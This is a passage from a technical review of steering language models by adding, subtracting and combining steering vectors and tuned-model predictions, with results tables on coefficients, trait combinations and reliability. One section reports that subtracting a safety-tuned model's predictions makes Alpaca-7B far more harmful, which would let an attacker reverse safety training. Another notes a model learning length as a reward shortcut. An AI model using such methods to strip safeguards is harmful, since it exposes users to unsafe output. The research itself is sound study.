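| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The model trained on 20% of the data ended up scoring higher than the one trained on all of it. As α increased, rewards rose to a peak and then fell. For the model trained on 40% of the data, even a very small α made answers much longer without a lasting improvement. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned to write longer answers as a shortcut, since the preferred answers in the data averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. Rewards generally peaked when answers were between 500 and 600 tokens long, well above both averages.

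The direction also has to come from preference training. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its instruction-tuned version produced a worse model, and extrapolating between two models with different pretrained weights could make the output collapse. Extrapolating between two separately trained versions of a chat model didn't help either, even when the later version was better.

### Why a stronger push stops working

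A steering vector's coefficient doesn't correspond to a training penalty, but it has a similar limit. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which one linear layer turns an activation into logits. Adding α times a steering vector then adds αM to each token's logit, where M measures how much more likely the token is after the positive examples than after the negative ones. Differentiating the softmax gives

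rate of change of log P(token) = M(token) − average M

where the average is over the model's current predictions. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with high M and the average rises. A token therefore gains probability until the average overtakes its own M, then loses it.

Suppose M is 0 for "adequate", 1 for "good" and 2 for "wonderful":

| α | adequate | good | wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|
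| 0 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 56% | 39% | 5% |
| 2 | 28% | 53% | 19% |
| 3 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 12% | 88% |

A developer who wanted warmer reviews might be happy with α = 2. At α = 5, nearly every review uses the most extreme word available, which helps explain why heavily steered models repeat themselves. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in eleven real language models. The peak comes at a different α for each prompt, so the same coefficient can be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

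Whole behaviours follow a similar curve. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient increased, trait scores typically peaked at a low or moderate value and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A few formatting traits kept improving with stronger steering. The researchers tested whether the separation between positive and negative examples could predict the best setting, but it had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (−0.045). Vectors made from more examples tolerated larger coefficients.

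### Training toward a value also encodes its opposite

By the reward identity, subtracting a model's log-ratio should make it pursue the opposite of its reward. Shi and colleagues tested this with two copies of Alpaca-7B, an open chat model. They tuned one on judgements of which of two responses was better and the other on judgements of which was safer. They then gave the safety model increasingly negative weights, keeping the total at 1:

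| Weights (better, safer) | 1, 0 | 2, −1 | 3, −2 | 4, −3 | 5, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness score | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |
| Helpfulness score | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |

The combined model became much more harmful while remaining about as helpful. More than half of the drop in harmlessness came with the first step. Combining the two models' weights instead of their predictions, with the same coefficients of (5, −4), produced no meaningful text.

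Shi and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to train an unsafe model, because safety training has already taught the model what unsafe responses look like. If a company releases a model's weights from before and after safety training, an attacker can use them to reverse that training. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction. The weights on the models' predictions had to total 1, so the helpfulness model's weight rose from 1 to 5 at the same time, and some of the harm may come from exaggerating helpfulness. Holding that weight at 1 and raising the reference model's weight instead would separate the two effects.

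### When only one sign works

Adding and subtracting a direction inside a network may not have opposite effects, even though negating a reward is mathematically symmetrical. The maze experiments that led Turner to his conjecture are an example. The network had learned to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of the maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

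Turner's team made a "cheese vector" by running the network on a maze with cheese, running it on the same maze without cheese, and subtracting the activations about halfway through. For a "top-right vector", they subtracted the activations for a maze from those for a version with an open path further toward the corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports the effects in 100 mazes, measured at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide:

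| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No effect on moving toward the cheese | Much less likely to move toward the cheese |
| Top-right | More likely to move toward the corner | No reduction in moving toward the corner |

Other coefficients made little difference in these tests, though Turner found that too large a coefficient on the top-right vector made the network's choices nonsensical.

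One of Turner's readers proposed that the vectors change what the network perceives. On this view, adding the top-right vector creates the illusion of a path to the corner. If the maze has no such path, there is nothing to remove, so subtracting the vector changes nothing. The proposal also fits the cheese result. Subtracting the cheese vector often made the network act as though it couldn't see the cheese, while adding it may add no information when the cheese is already visible. The network's design makes this plausible. Its next block begins by replacing negative numbers with zero, so pushing a signal from 0 to −2 has no effect along that route, although another route does carry negative values forward.

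Another reader disagreed, arguing that if the vector represents an attraction to the corner, computed from the path, subtracting it should weaken the attraction whether or not a path exists. Turner also found an exception to the pattern in a network trained with cheese in a slightly larger area, where adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in one maze. The explanation is therefore a reasonable but unsettled hypothesis.

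If this is right, subtracting a trait from a language model should have the most effect when the trait is already active. Subtracting flattery from an answer that contains none would do little or disturb something else. Language models are often less one-sided than the maze network, since adding and subtracting both worked for most of the behaviours Panickssery and colleagues tested. But a vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that on three of four tasks, vectors made by contrastive activation addition pushed the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that reliably detect a concept but suppress it when added.

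### "Not cruel" is not the same as kind

Even when subtraction works, it specifies only what to avoid. A kind reply, an indifferent one and a string of random words are all free of cruelty. Subtracting cruelty does not favour the kind one over the others, so the choice among them still depends on the original model's probabilities.

Subtraction can even raise the probability of nonsense, as it does for junk tokens, because a model tuned on fluent cruel text gives nonsense a lower probability than the original model does. In the table below, the second and third rows show each tuned model's log-ratio to the original, up to a constant, and the other rows show probabilities.

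| | Kind | Indifferent | Nonsense | Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.010 | 0.240 |
| Log-ratio, cruel model | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Log-ratio, kind model | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Cruel subtracted, coefficient 1 | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.086 | 0.038 |
| Cruel subtracted, coefficient 2 | 0.231 | 0.346 | 0.420 | 0.003 |
| Kind minus cruel, coefficient 1 | 0.818 | 0.166 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
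| Kind minus cruel, coefficient 2 | 0.972 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

If we only subtract the cruel model's predictions, the most likely reply is indifferent at a coefficient of 1 and nonsense at a coefficient of 2. Adding a kind model's predictions fixes both problems. It directly raises the probability of the kind reply, and because the kind and cruel models give nonsense equally low probability, their effects on it cancel. This matches the earlier film-review experiment, in which adding a positive expert while subtracting a negative one worked far better than subtraction alone.

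Most traits have several opposites, so the developer has to choose one. The opposite of flattery could be candour, silence or insults. For steering vectors, Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish negative examples that express an opposite concept from random ones that merely lack the trait. Subtracting the vector moves the model toward whatever the negative examples have in common, which is candour if they are all candid but nothing in particular if they are random.

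### Choosing a coefficient

The experiments suggest a procedure that works for any of the methods:

1. **Set a floor before testing.** Choose a score for the trait, a score for fluency, and a task that the edit shouldn't affect, such as mathematics. Decide how much loss is acceptable. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), for example, marks off every setting whose fluency and format score isn't above 4.0.
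2. **Put the coefficient on a meaningful scale.** For a tuned model, 1 is the strength it was trained at. For a steering vector, use multiples of the average length of an activation, as *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) does. There, the added vector often had to be at least as long as the activation itself.
3. **Try a wide range, including zero and both signs.** Zero gives the baseline, and the opposite sign reveals a vector that works backwards.
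4. **Discard every setting below the floor, then take the smallest coefficient that gives most of the remaining gain.** In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect of steering levelled off as the coefficient grew, while perplexity and repetition became sharply worse. Some loss may be worth accepting. The value-steering method in *VISPA* (2026) raised perplexity from 13.98 to 16.05.
5. **Check the choice on new prompts with a different judge.** Otherwise the coefficient may simply exploit the first judge's preferences, such as a liking for long answers.
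6. **If no fixed coefficient passes, vary it.** *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes rules that steer only the first few tokens or let the push fade as the text continues. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) moves only the activations on the wrong side of a boundary, and moves them to a set target, so that text which already shows the wanted trait stays as it is.

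## Combining several values at once

A developer who wants a model to be honest, kind and brief needs three edits that work together. Turner's count of nearly ten million settings for ten traits assumed that steering vectors could be combined without interfering with one another. Sums of whole models' predictions have a partial guarantee, and weight disentanglement describes when task vectors do not interfere, but no comparable result covers steering vectors. Researchers have therefore had to test combinations directly, and the results of plain addition have ranged from apparent success to almost complete failure.

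### The geometry of a sum

Adding two steering vectors of length 1 moves the activation along each vector's direction by 1 from that vector itself, plus the cosine of the angle between them from the other. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these cosines for five conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. At layer 14, "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so adding both moves the activation only 0.55 along each direction. "Casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, so adding both moves it 1.46 along each.

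Vectors also differ in length. In a second set of traits, which included deception, empathy and humour, the longest vector was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. The last two rows below combine that ratio with the cosines for the tones, to illustrate what could happen:

| Cosine | Lengths of A and B | Movement along A | Movement along B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.45 | 1 and 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
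| 0.46 | 1 and 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| −0.45 | 2.8 and 1 | 2.35 | −0.26 |
| 0.46 | 2.8 and 1 | 3.26 | 2.29 |

In the fourth row, the developer adds B, but the activation moves away from B. Rescaling the vectors to the same length prevents this but doesn't remove the overlap. To move the activation by 1 along both "concise" and "expert", the developer has to multiply both vectors by 1/0.55, or about 1.82. The total shift then has a length of 1.91, compared with 1.41 for two perpendicular vectors, and longer shifts tend to damage the text. Each additional vector changes the coefficients required for all the others.

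Another remedy is to orthogonalise the vectors by removing from the second whatever part lies along the first. For "concise" and "expert", this restores the first push to 1 but cuts the second to 0.35, so the result depends on which trait the developer puts first. Some of the conflict probably comes from the traits themselves. The "concise" vector was built from prompts for minimal words and the "expert" vector from prompts for technical vocabulary and research citations, and no coefficient can fully satisfy both.

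These calculations describe only the layer where the developer adds the vectors. Later layers respond nonlinearly, and the angles between vectors change with depth. Ghasemi's team found that the same pair of tones could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. The best direction for two traits together may also not be a sum of their separate vectors. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) points out that combinations of single-trait vectors cover only a small part of the activation space. It proposes making a vector from examples that show both traits, then checking whether the single-trait vectors can account for it.

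### Thirty-six writing styles

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made persona vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, sarcasm, emojis and rhyme, in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tuned each vector separately, searching two layers and a range of coefficients for the setting that expressed the trait most while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100.

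Even single vectors varied in how well they worked. Those for bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone were among the ten most effective in both models, while those for rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten least effective. The researchers suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text and resemble a model's usual style. A steering vector pushes every token the same way, but rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines.

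They then applied two vectors at once in four ways:

- **Orthogonalised.** Remove the second vector's overlap with the first, multiply each vector by its own coefficient and add them.
- **Different layers.** Add each vector at its own best layer. If both have the same best layer, move the second one down by one.
- **Tuned mean.** Multiply each vector by its own coefficient and average the results.
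- **Equal lengths.** Rescale the vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by one shared coefficient.

The table shows how many points of trait expression each method lost compared with using one vector at a time, and how coherent the text was. Trait expression and coherence are both scored from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen, expression lost | Qwen, coherence | Llama, expression lost | Llama, coherence |
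|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Equal lengths, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, and one trait often dominated the other. The first three methods also produced largely incoherent text, partly because the tuning favoured the strongest setting that a model could tolerate from one vector, and two vectors at that strength are likely to be too much. The comparison between these three methods is also less informative because orthogonalising and averaging require a shared layer, so all three did the same thing for traits with different best layers.

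Subbiah and colleagues tested combinations of up to four vectors by having the models write emails and summaries. GPT-4o scored the text on each preference from −2 to 2. With every method, the scores fell as the number of vectors rose. At four vectors, most methods scored zero or less, meaning that the text showed no sign of the requested styles or went against them.

When the vectors had equal lengths, however, coherence improved as the researchers added more of them, probably because averaging dilutes each one. The average of four perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length one half, and it moves the activation only a quarter as far along each direction as that vector alone would. The researchers kept the shared coefficient fixed, so each trait received less steering as they added vectors. They suggest raising the coefficient, which adds another setting to tune. The other methods became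 incoherent, so a larger coefficient would not help them.

The four-vector test also introduced a new task. The researchers had tuned the vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and many vectors produced weaker traits in emails and summaries even when used alone. The drop was larger in summaries, perhaps because they are usually impersonal. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became much stronger. The weak results with four vectors therefore reflect both the change of task and the combination of traits. The judge and the scoring scale changed too, so some of the apparent loss from changing tasks may not be real.

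### Every pair of nineteen traits

The outcome may also depend on how the model behaves without steering. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) scored 53 traits from 0 to 100 in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait *natural* if the unsteered model scores at least 70 and the strongest steering adds no more than 10 points, *steerable* if it starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10, and *intractable* otherwise.

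Nine traits related to carrying out tasks, including "ethical" and "collaborative", were natural in both models. Hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination were among the most steerable in Qwen3-8B. The categories differ between models, and adding the vector for a natural trait can weaken that trait. Humour, for example, was natural in gpt-oss-20b, and adding its vector lowered the humour score by 27 points on average. The unsteered score alone gave the right category for 49 of the 53 traits in Qwen3-8B, so a developer can usually identify a trait's category without steering the model.

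The researchers steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. They added both vectors at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5, and compared each trait's score with its best score when the model was steered with that trait alone. A pair was *constructive* if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. It was *dominant* if one trait stayed at 50 or more while the other lost over 20, and *destructive* if both lost over 20.

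| Pair | Number | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average total of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 172 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 119 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71 |
| All pairs | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 | 86 |

All 40 destructive pairs joined two traits that the model didn't already show strongly. In those pairs, the two scores averaged only 28 each. Zeng and colleagues conclude that including a trait the model already shows strongly prevents the combination from collapsing.

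Much of this has a simpler explanation. By definition, a model shows a natural trait with little or no help from its vector, so combining that vector with another is close to steering with the other alone. Such a pair is destructive only if the natural trait drops by more than 20 points even with its own vector added. The lack of destructive pairs may therefore mean that one vector rarely removes a default behaviour, rather than that defaults stabilise combinations.

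But the vectors for natural traits did have some effect. In the 22 dominant pairs that mixed the two categories, the steerable trait usually lost, whereas it would have kept its score if the natural trait's vector had done nothing. That vector may have opposed the steerable trait, as agreeableness might oppose anger, or adding any vector of the same length could have disrupted it. Replacing the natural trait's vector with a random one of equal length would help to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't run this control.

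They also used only the largest coefficient, so some pairs may have failed because two overlapping vectors pushed so far in their shared direction that the text broke down. The angles between the vectors support this explanation. Destructive pairs had the highest average cosine, 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. Vectors that cancelled each other would have negative cosines. Several of the failed pairs also combined traits that go together easily in ordinary speech, such as anger with evil and evil with sarcasm. The categories depend only on trait scores, which would fall whether the traits cancelled or the text became nonsense.

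Repeating the tests of the 120 steerable pairs at half strength would show how many of the failures came from steering too strongly. The study added both vectors in all 171 pairs. It did not test adding one vector and subtracting the other, as a developer who wants more honesty and less flattery would do.

### Plain addition that worked

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, got predictable results by simply adding vectors together. They made ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Models often describe themselves differently from how they behave, so the researchers rewrote a standard 44-item personality questionnaire as scenarios and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the responses.

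Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Subtracting "solitary" from "outgoing" raised extraversion more than "outgoing" alone did.

These combinations are easier than a random pair would be. In the researchers' separate test of single vectors, the model scored 91 out of 100 for compassion without steering, so the first sum mostly had to change the other trait. Vectors for opposite traits point in nearly opposite directions, so subtracting "solitary" is much like adding "outgoing" again. Subtracting "compassionate" is better evidence, because it had to remove a strong default while preserving an added trait.

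Feng and colleagues also let the coefficients vary. Before each reply, the model reads the conversation and chooses a coefficient from −2 to 2 for each of the five dimensions. The software ignores coefficients from −0.5 to 0.5, inclusive, and adds the weighted sum of the remaining vectors. In one scenario, a food-truck owner with a growing queue is invited to join a local association, and the steered reply sounds suitably overwhelmed. On 800 such scenarios, the method won up to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. It scored 9.60 on a separate personality benchmark, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning, but the researchers credit that result to the individual vectors rather than to combinations.

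### Giving each vector its own layer

Developers can also add each vector at a different layer. *SYNC* (2026), which presents a method for choosing layers while the model runs, summarises earlier experiments in which behaviours interfered with one another less this way than when the vectors were merged and added at one layer.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined vectors for output language and conciseness in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion weights. They first tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. The language vector worked best early in the network (layer 6 in the 8B Llama model) and the conciseness vector nearer the middle (layer 14). They then added both vectors together, each at its own layer. The score combined whether the reply was in the requested language, how much shorter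 it was than an unsteered reply, and whether it answered the question.

The combination could produce short, relevant answers in the requested language, but it generally scored below a prompt that asked for both. Results varied between languages. The 14B Qwen model did best and the 8B Llama model worst.

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular. The language and conciseness vectors mostly were, but they overlapped slightly in later layers. The overlap was greater for languages whose text the model splits into more tokens, which suggests that the vectors partly reflected length. This overlap may explain some of the variation between languages, but the mixed results suggest that nearly perpendicular vectors can still combine poorly.

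### Rotating the activation

Adding vectors also changes the activation's length, sometimes by a lot. Ghasemi and colleagues designed ORBIT to turn the activation instead, keeping its length the same. For each token, the software follows these steps:

1. Measure how far the activation points toward or away from each trait.
2. Give no weight to a trait that the activation already points toward. Give any other trait a weight equal to the distance it points away.
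3. Combine the weighted trait directions into one target direction.
4. Turn the part of the activation that concerns these traits to face the target, and leave the rest unchanged.

Suppose two trait vectors are perpendicular, and the activation measures −3 along one and −4 along the other. If the weights are 3 and 4, the rotation changes these measurements to 3 and 4. The part of the activation in the plane of the two vectors keeps its length of 5. An optional "boost" then adds a multiple of the weighted sum of the trait vectors, using the same weights.

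The researchers compared ORBIT with ordinary addition on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. One test used the five tones and the other used five behavioural traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. They tried every combination of one, two and three traits, and GPT-4o mini scored the responses from 0 to 10. These are the average gains over the unsteered models:

| Traits at once | Behaviours, addition | Behaviours, ORBIT | Tones, addition | Tones, ORBIT |
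|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.09 | 2.22 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.91 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

ORBIT kept most of its effect on the behavioural traits as more of them were combined. Its advantage on tones had almost disappeared when three were combined. Even for the opposed pair of "concise" and "expert", it raised the "concise" score only from 5.75 to 6.38 and the "expert" score only from 7.50 to 7.69.

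Much of the benefit may come from the boost rather than the rotation. For pairs of behavioural traits in Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost at its normal strength. This is stronger evidence for adding vectors only where they are needed than for replacing addition with rotation.

ORBIT can also subtract a trait by reversing its direction. In one test, the researchers raised the "casual" score from 1.50 to 8.19 while lowering the "expert" score from 7.31 to 1.41. Coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100. Casual text rarely sounds like an expert's, so raising one trait probably helps lower the other. The test therefore doesn't show that ORBIT can lower one trait while raising an unrelated one.

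### Training the strengths together

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vectors fixed but trains a *gate* to set each coefficient. For an activation *h*, the coefficient is w·h + b, with *w* and *b* learned separately for each layer. The coefficient can therefore change from token to token and even become negative. Training uses examples of the wanted behaviour and leaves the model itself unchanged.

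A gate trained alone may respond wrongly to an activation that another vector has already changed. The researchers therefore trained the gates for each combination together, with both vectors active. They tested 126 pairs on nine models. Each pair combined one of nine languages with one of 14 behaviours, such as formality or humour. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are low if the response fails to meet any part of the request.

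| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained around a fixed first gate | 78.3 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Addition with constant coefficients | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |

Joint training added 17.7 points to the score of gates that already worked separately, which is direct evidence that interference had been a problem. The jointly trained gates also scored at least 80 on every model when the researchers combined three attributes. They damaged general knowledge less than constant coefficients did. On four standard tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with a pair of jointly trained gates and 41.6% with constant coefficients.

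After joint training, the gates were more often strong at the same time, so they did not succeed by taking turns. Their coefficients had the same sign in 39% of cases, down from 71%, and one gate often added its vector while the other subtracted. Constant coefficients still failed often even though the vectors were nearly perpendicular on average, so the strength at each token evidently mattered as well as the directions.

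Joint gates are less convenient than vector arithmetic because each combination needs its own example text and training, whereas a developer can add two existing vectors immediately. Covering every group of three among ten values would take 120 rounds of training. The gates did work in six languages that the researchers hadn't used in training, so at least some changes don't require retraining.

### Learning a token for "and"

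Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, combined behaviours through the model's input. They trained one artificial token for each behaviour, so that the model would make nearly the same predictions with the token as with a written instruction. They then froze those tokens and trained another to mean "and". To request a short answer in Spanish, the software appends the Spanish token, the "and" token and the length token to the user's prompt. The model's own layers combine the behaviours, so the software doesn't compute a sum.

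The researchers tested 15 requirements that software can check, including five languages, ranges of word counts and the use of capitals. They kept four requirements out of the training for "and" to see whether it would work with unfamiliar behaviours. The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-8B that met every requirement:

| Method | Two behaviours, familiar | Two, unfamiliar | Three, familiar | Three, unfamiliar |
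|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering tokens with "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Steering tokens without "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Summed activation vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The "and" token was trained only on pairs, yet it raised accuracy on unfamiliar groups of three from 33.2% to 59.5%. The ordinary word "and" reached 47.1% in the same position. Accuracy still depended on the order of the tokens. Rearranging three tokens changed it by 25.5 percentage points on average, compared with 18.1 for rearranging the written instructions.

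The near-zero scores for summed vectors are weak evidence against steering in general, because the researchers used only one layer and one fixed multiplier, and the resulting text was mostly broken. Steering tokens have no coefficient in these tests, so a developer can request a trait but not set its strength.

### Why the studies disagree

Some traits are compatible, such as formality and writing in German or Japanese, but "concise" and "expert" conflict over which details to include. Adding values together looks easier when the model already shows the traits, as it did with compassion in Feng's experiment. It looks harder when a requirement is exact, because a constant push toward brevity can shorten an answer but can't make it stop between 50 and 70 words.

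Studies that added vectors at separate layers also spaced them differently. Kang's team placed two vectors eight layers apart in the smaller Llama model. The study of writing styles placed two vectors either four layers apart or in neighbouring layers, which gave the model less chance to process one before receiving the next. Gurgurov's version of constant addition added each vector at every layer, so its score of 49.6 is weak evidence of how well a pair of vectors works when each is added once.

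The choice of strength may explain more of the disagreement between studies than any other difference. The studies that found the worst interference used either coefficients tuned for a single vector or the largest coefficient tested. Ghasemi's team instead searched for a new strength for each combination and kept the largest that left the text coherent. Adding vectors this way had only small effects but rarely ruined the text. Researchers who let the strength depend on the current activation generally got even better results.

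Results vary by model even with the same method. Combining two writing styles reduced their expression more in Qwen than in Llama under four of the five settings. Of the 19 general traits, Qwen3-8B showed three by default and gpt-oss-20b showed seven, so a pair of traits that are both absent by default in one model may include a default trait in the other. Nearly all the tests used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and none used a leading commercial model.

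The scoring method also affects the results. Gurgurov's team used a harmonic mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when scores are uneven. A reply that scores 100 for language and 20 for formality has a harmonic mean of 33 and an ordinary average of 60. This may help explain why ORBIT did better than addition in its own paper but slightly worse in the later test.

The number of traits in the judge's instructions may change the scores. In the ORBIT experiments, the unsteered models' average score rose from 3.9 for single tones to 5.0 for pairs and 5.2 for groups of three. It should have stayed about the same, because each tone appeared equally often among the singles, pairs and groups of three. Some of the apparent decline in steering's effect could therefore come from the judge.

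In all three studies that compared constant addition with written instructions, the instructions did better on average (for Kang's team, this refers to language and conciseness). The two methods can also be combined. Using steering tokens and written instructions together, Radevski's team met 62.9% of the unfamiliar three-part requests, more than with either method alone.

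## Checking that the intended value changed

Suppose a developer adds an honesty vector to a model and its score on an honesty test rises from 50% to 66%. The model may have become more honest. It may instead have become likelier to answer "Yes", or started writing longer answers that the judge model happens to like. Eight tests help to tell these cases apart:

| Test | What a good result rules out |
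|---|---|
| 1. New prompts of the same kind, scored one by one | The edit works only on its own training examples, or only on average |
| 2. Prompts of a different kind, such as another language or written answers instead of multiple choice | The effect depends on the format |
| 3. Questions that force a decision | Only the tone changed |
| 4. A comparison of the model's reasoning with its final answer | The edit changed the answer without changing the reasons for it |
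| 5. Traits that should have stayed the same | The edit moved something broader than the intended value |
| 6. General ability | The trait rose at the expense of competence |
| 7. A random vector of the same length | Any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect |
| 8. A plain prompt asking for the trait | The edit was unnecessary |

The tests apply to every method in this family. For an edit to the weights, the seventh test uses a random change of the same size, as in the toxicity experiment by Ilharco and colleagues. But most of the evidence on reliability is about steering vectors.

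### One prompt at a time

Early papers on steering mostly reported averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues gave the first systematic warning about what those averages hid. They used contrastive activation addition to make vectors for 40 behaviours in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each new multiple-choice question, they measured the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The vector works as intended on a question if the slope is positive, and pushes the model the wrong way if it is negative.

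Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and several behaviours had them on almost half their questions. A vector unrelated to the behaviour should give negative slopes on roughly half the questions by chance.

Part of the trouble came from the answer labels. Some vectors worked much better when the wanted answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", or better for option A than for option B. An average can hide this. Suppose a vector is tested on 100 honesty questions. "Yes" is the honest answer to half of them, and the unsteered model gives each answer a probability of 50%. The vector raises the honest answer's logit, relative to the other answer's, by 3 on 20 clear-cut questions and by 1 on the other 80. It also raises the logit of "Yes", relative to "No", by 2 on every question.

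| Honest answer | Questions | Push toward honesty | Effect of favouring "Yes" | Total | Probability of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, clear-cut | 10 | +3 | +2 | +5 | 99% |
| Yes, other | 40 | +1 | +2 | +3 | 95% |
| No, clear-cut | 10 | +3 | −2 | +1 | 73% |
| No, other | 40 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 27% |
| Average | | +1.4 | 0 | +1.4 | 66% |

The average rises from 50% to 66%, but the model becomes less honest on 40 of the 100 questions. The preference for "Yes" doesn't show in the average because the test is balanced. A developer can detect it by scoring the "Yes" and "No" questions separately and reporting the share of questions on which the model became less honest.

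Tan and colleagues had already balanced their training examples and the bias remained, though balancing is still a sensible precaution. The usual corrections for a model that favours option A don't help either, because they adjust how likely the model is to choose A before steering, whereas this bias concerns how far steering can change that likelihood.

Logit differences can also make steering look more successful than it is. If steering raises the difference from −6 to −4, the probability of the wanted answer goes from 0.2% to 1.8%, and the model still almost always gives the other answer. Counting how many answers changed helps catch this.

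### Which vectors turn out unreliable

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the model's activations. He made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs of examples for each, and tested them on 500 new prompts. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

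Two measurements on the training pairs predicted which behaviours would go badly. The first is *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences from the individual pairs. The second is the *discriminability index*, which places all the activations along the steering direction and computes

d′ = (distance between the two group averages) / (typical spread within a group)

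If the averages are 2 apart and the spread is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the spread is 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily, so no single shift can move most activations from one group to the other without overshooting or falling short.

Both measures had statistically significant correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of prompts that moved the wrong way. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, because differences pointing in conflicting directions cancel when averaged. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, the average cosine would be the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

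Braun also tried to improve the weak vectors with better training prompts. He compared seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions and some with five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but none was consistently better. Steering still moved between 29% and 43% of prompts the wrong way, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of training prompt were usually hard to steer with the others. Rewriting the training prompts probably won't help much when a vector is unreliable.

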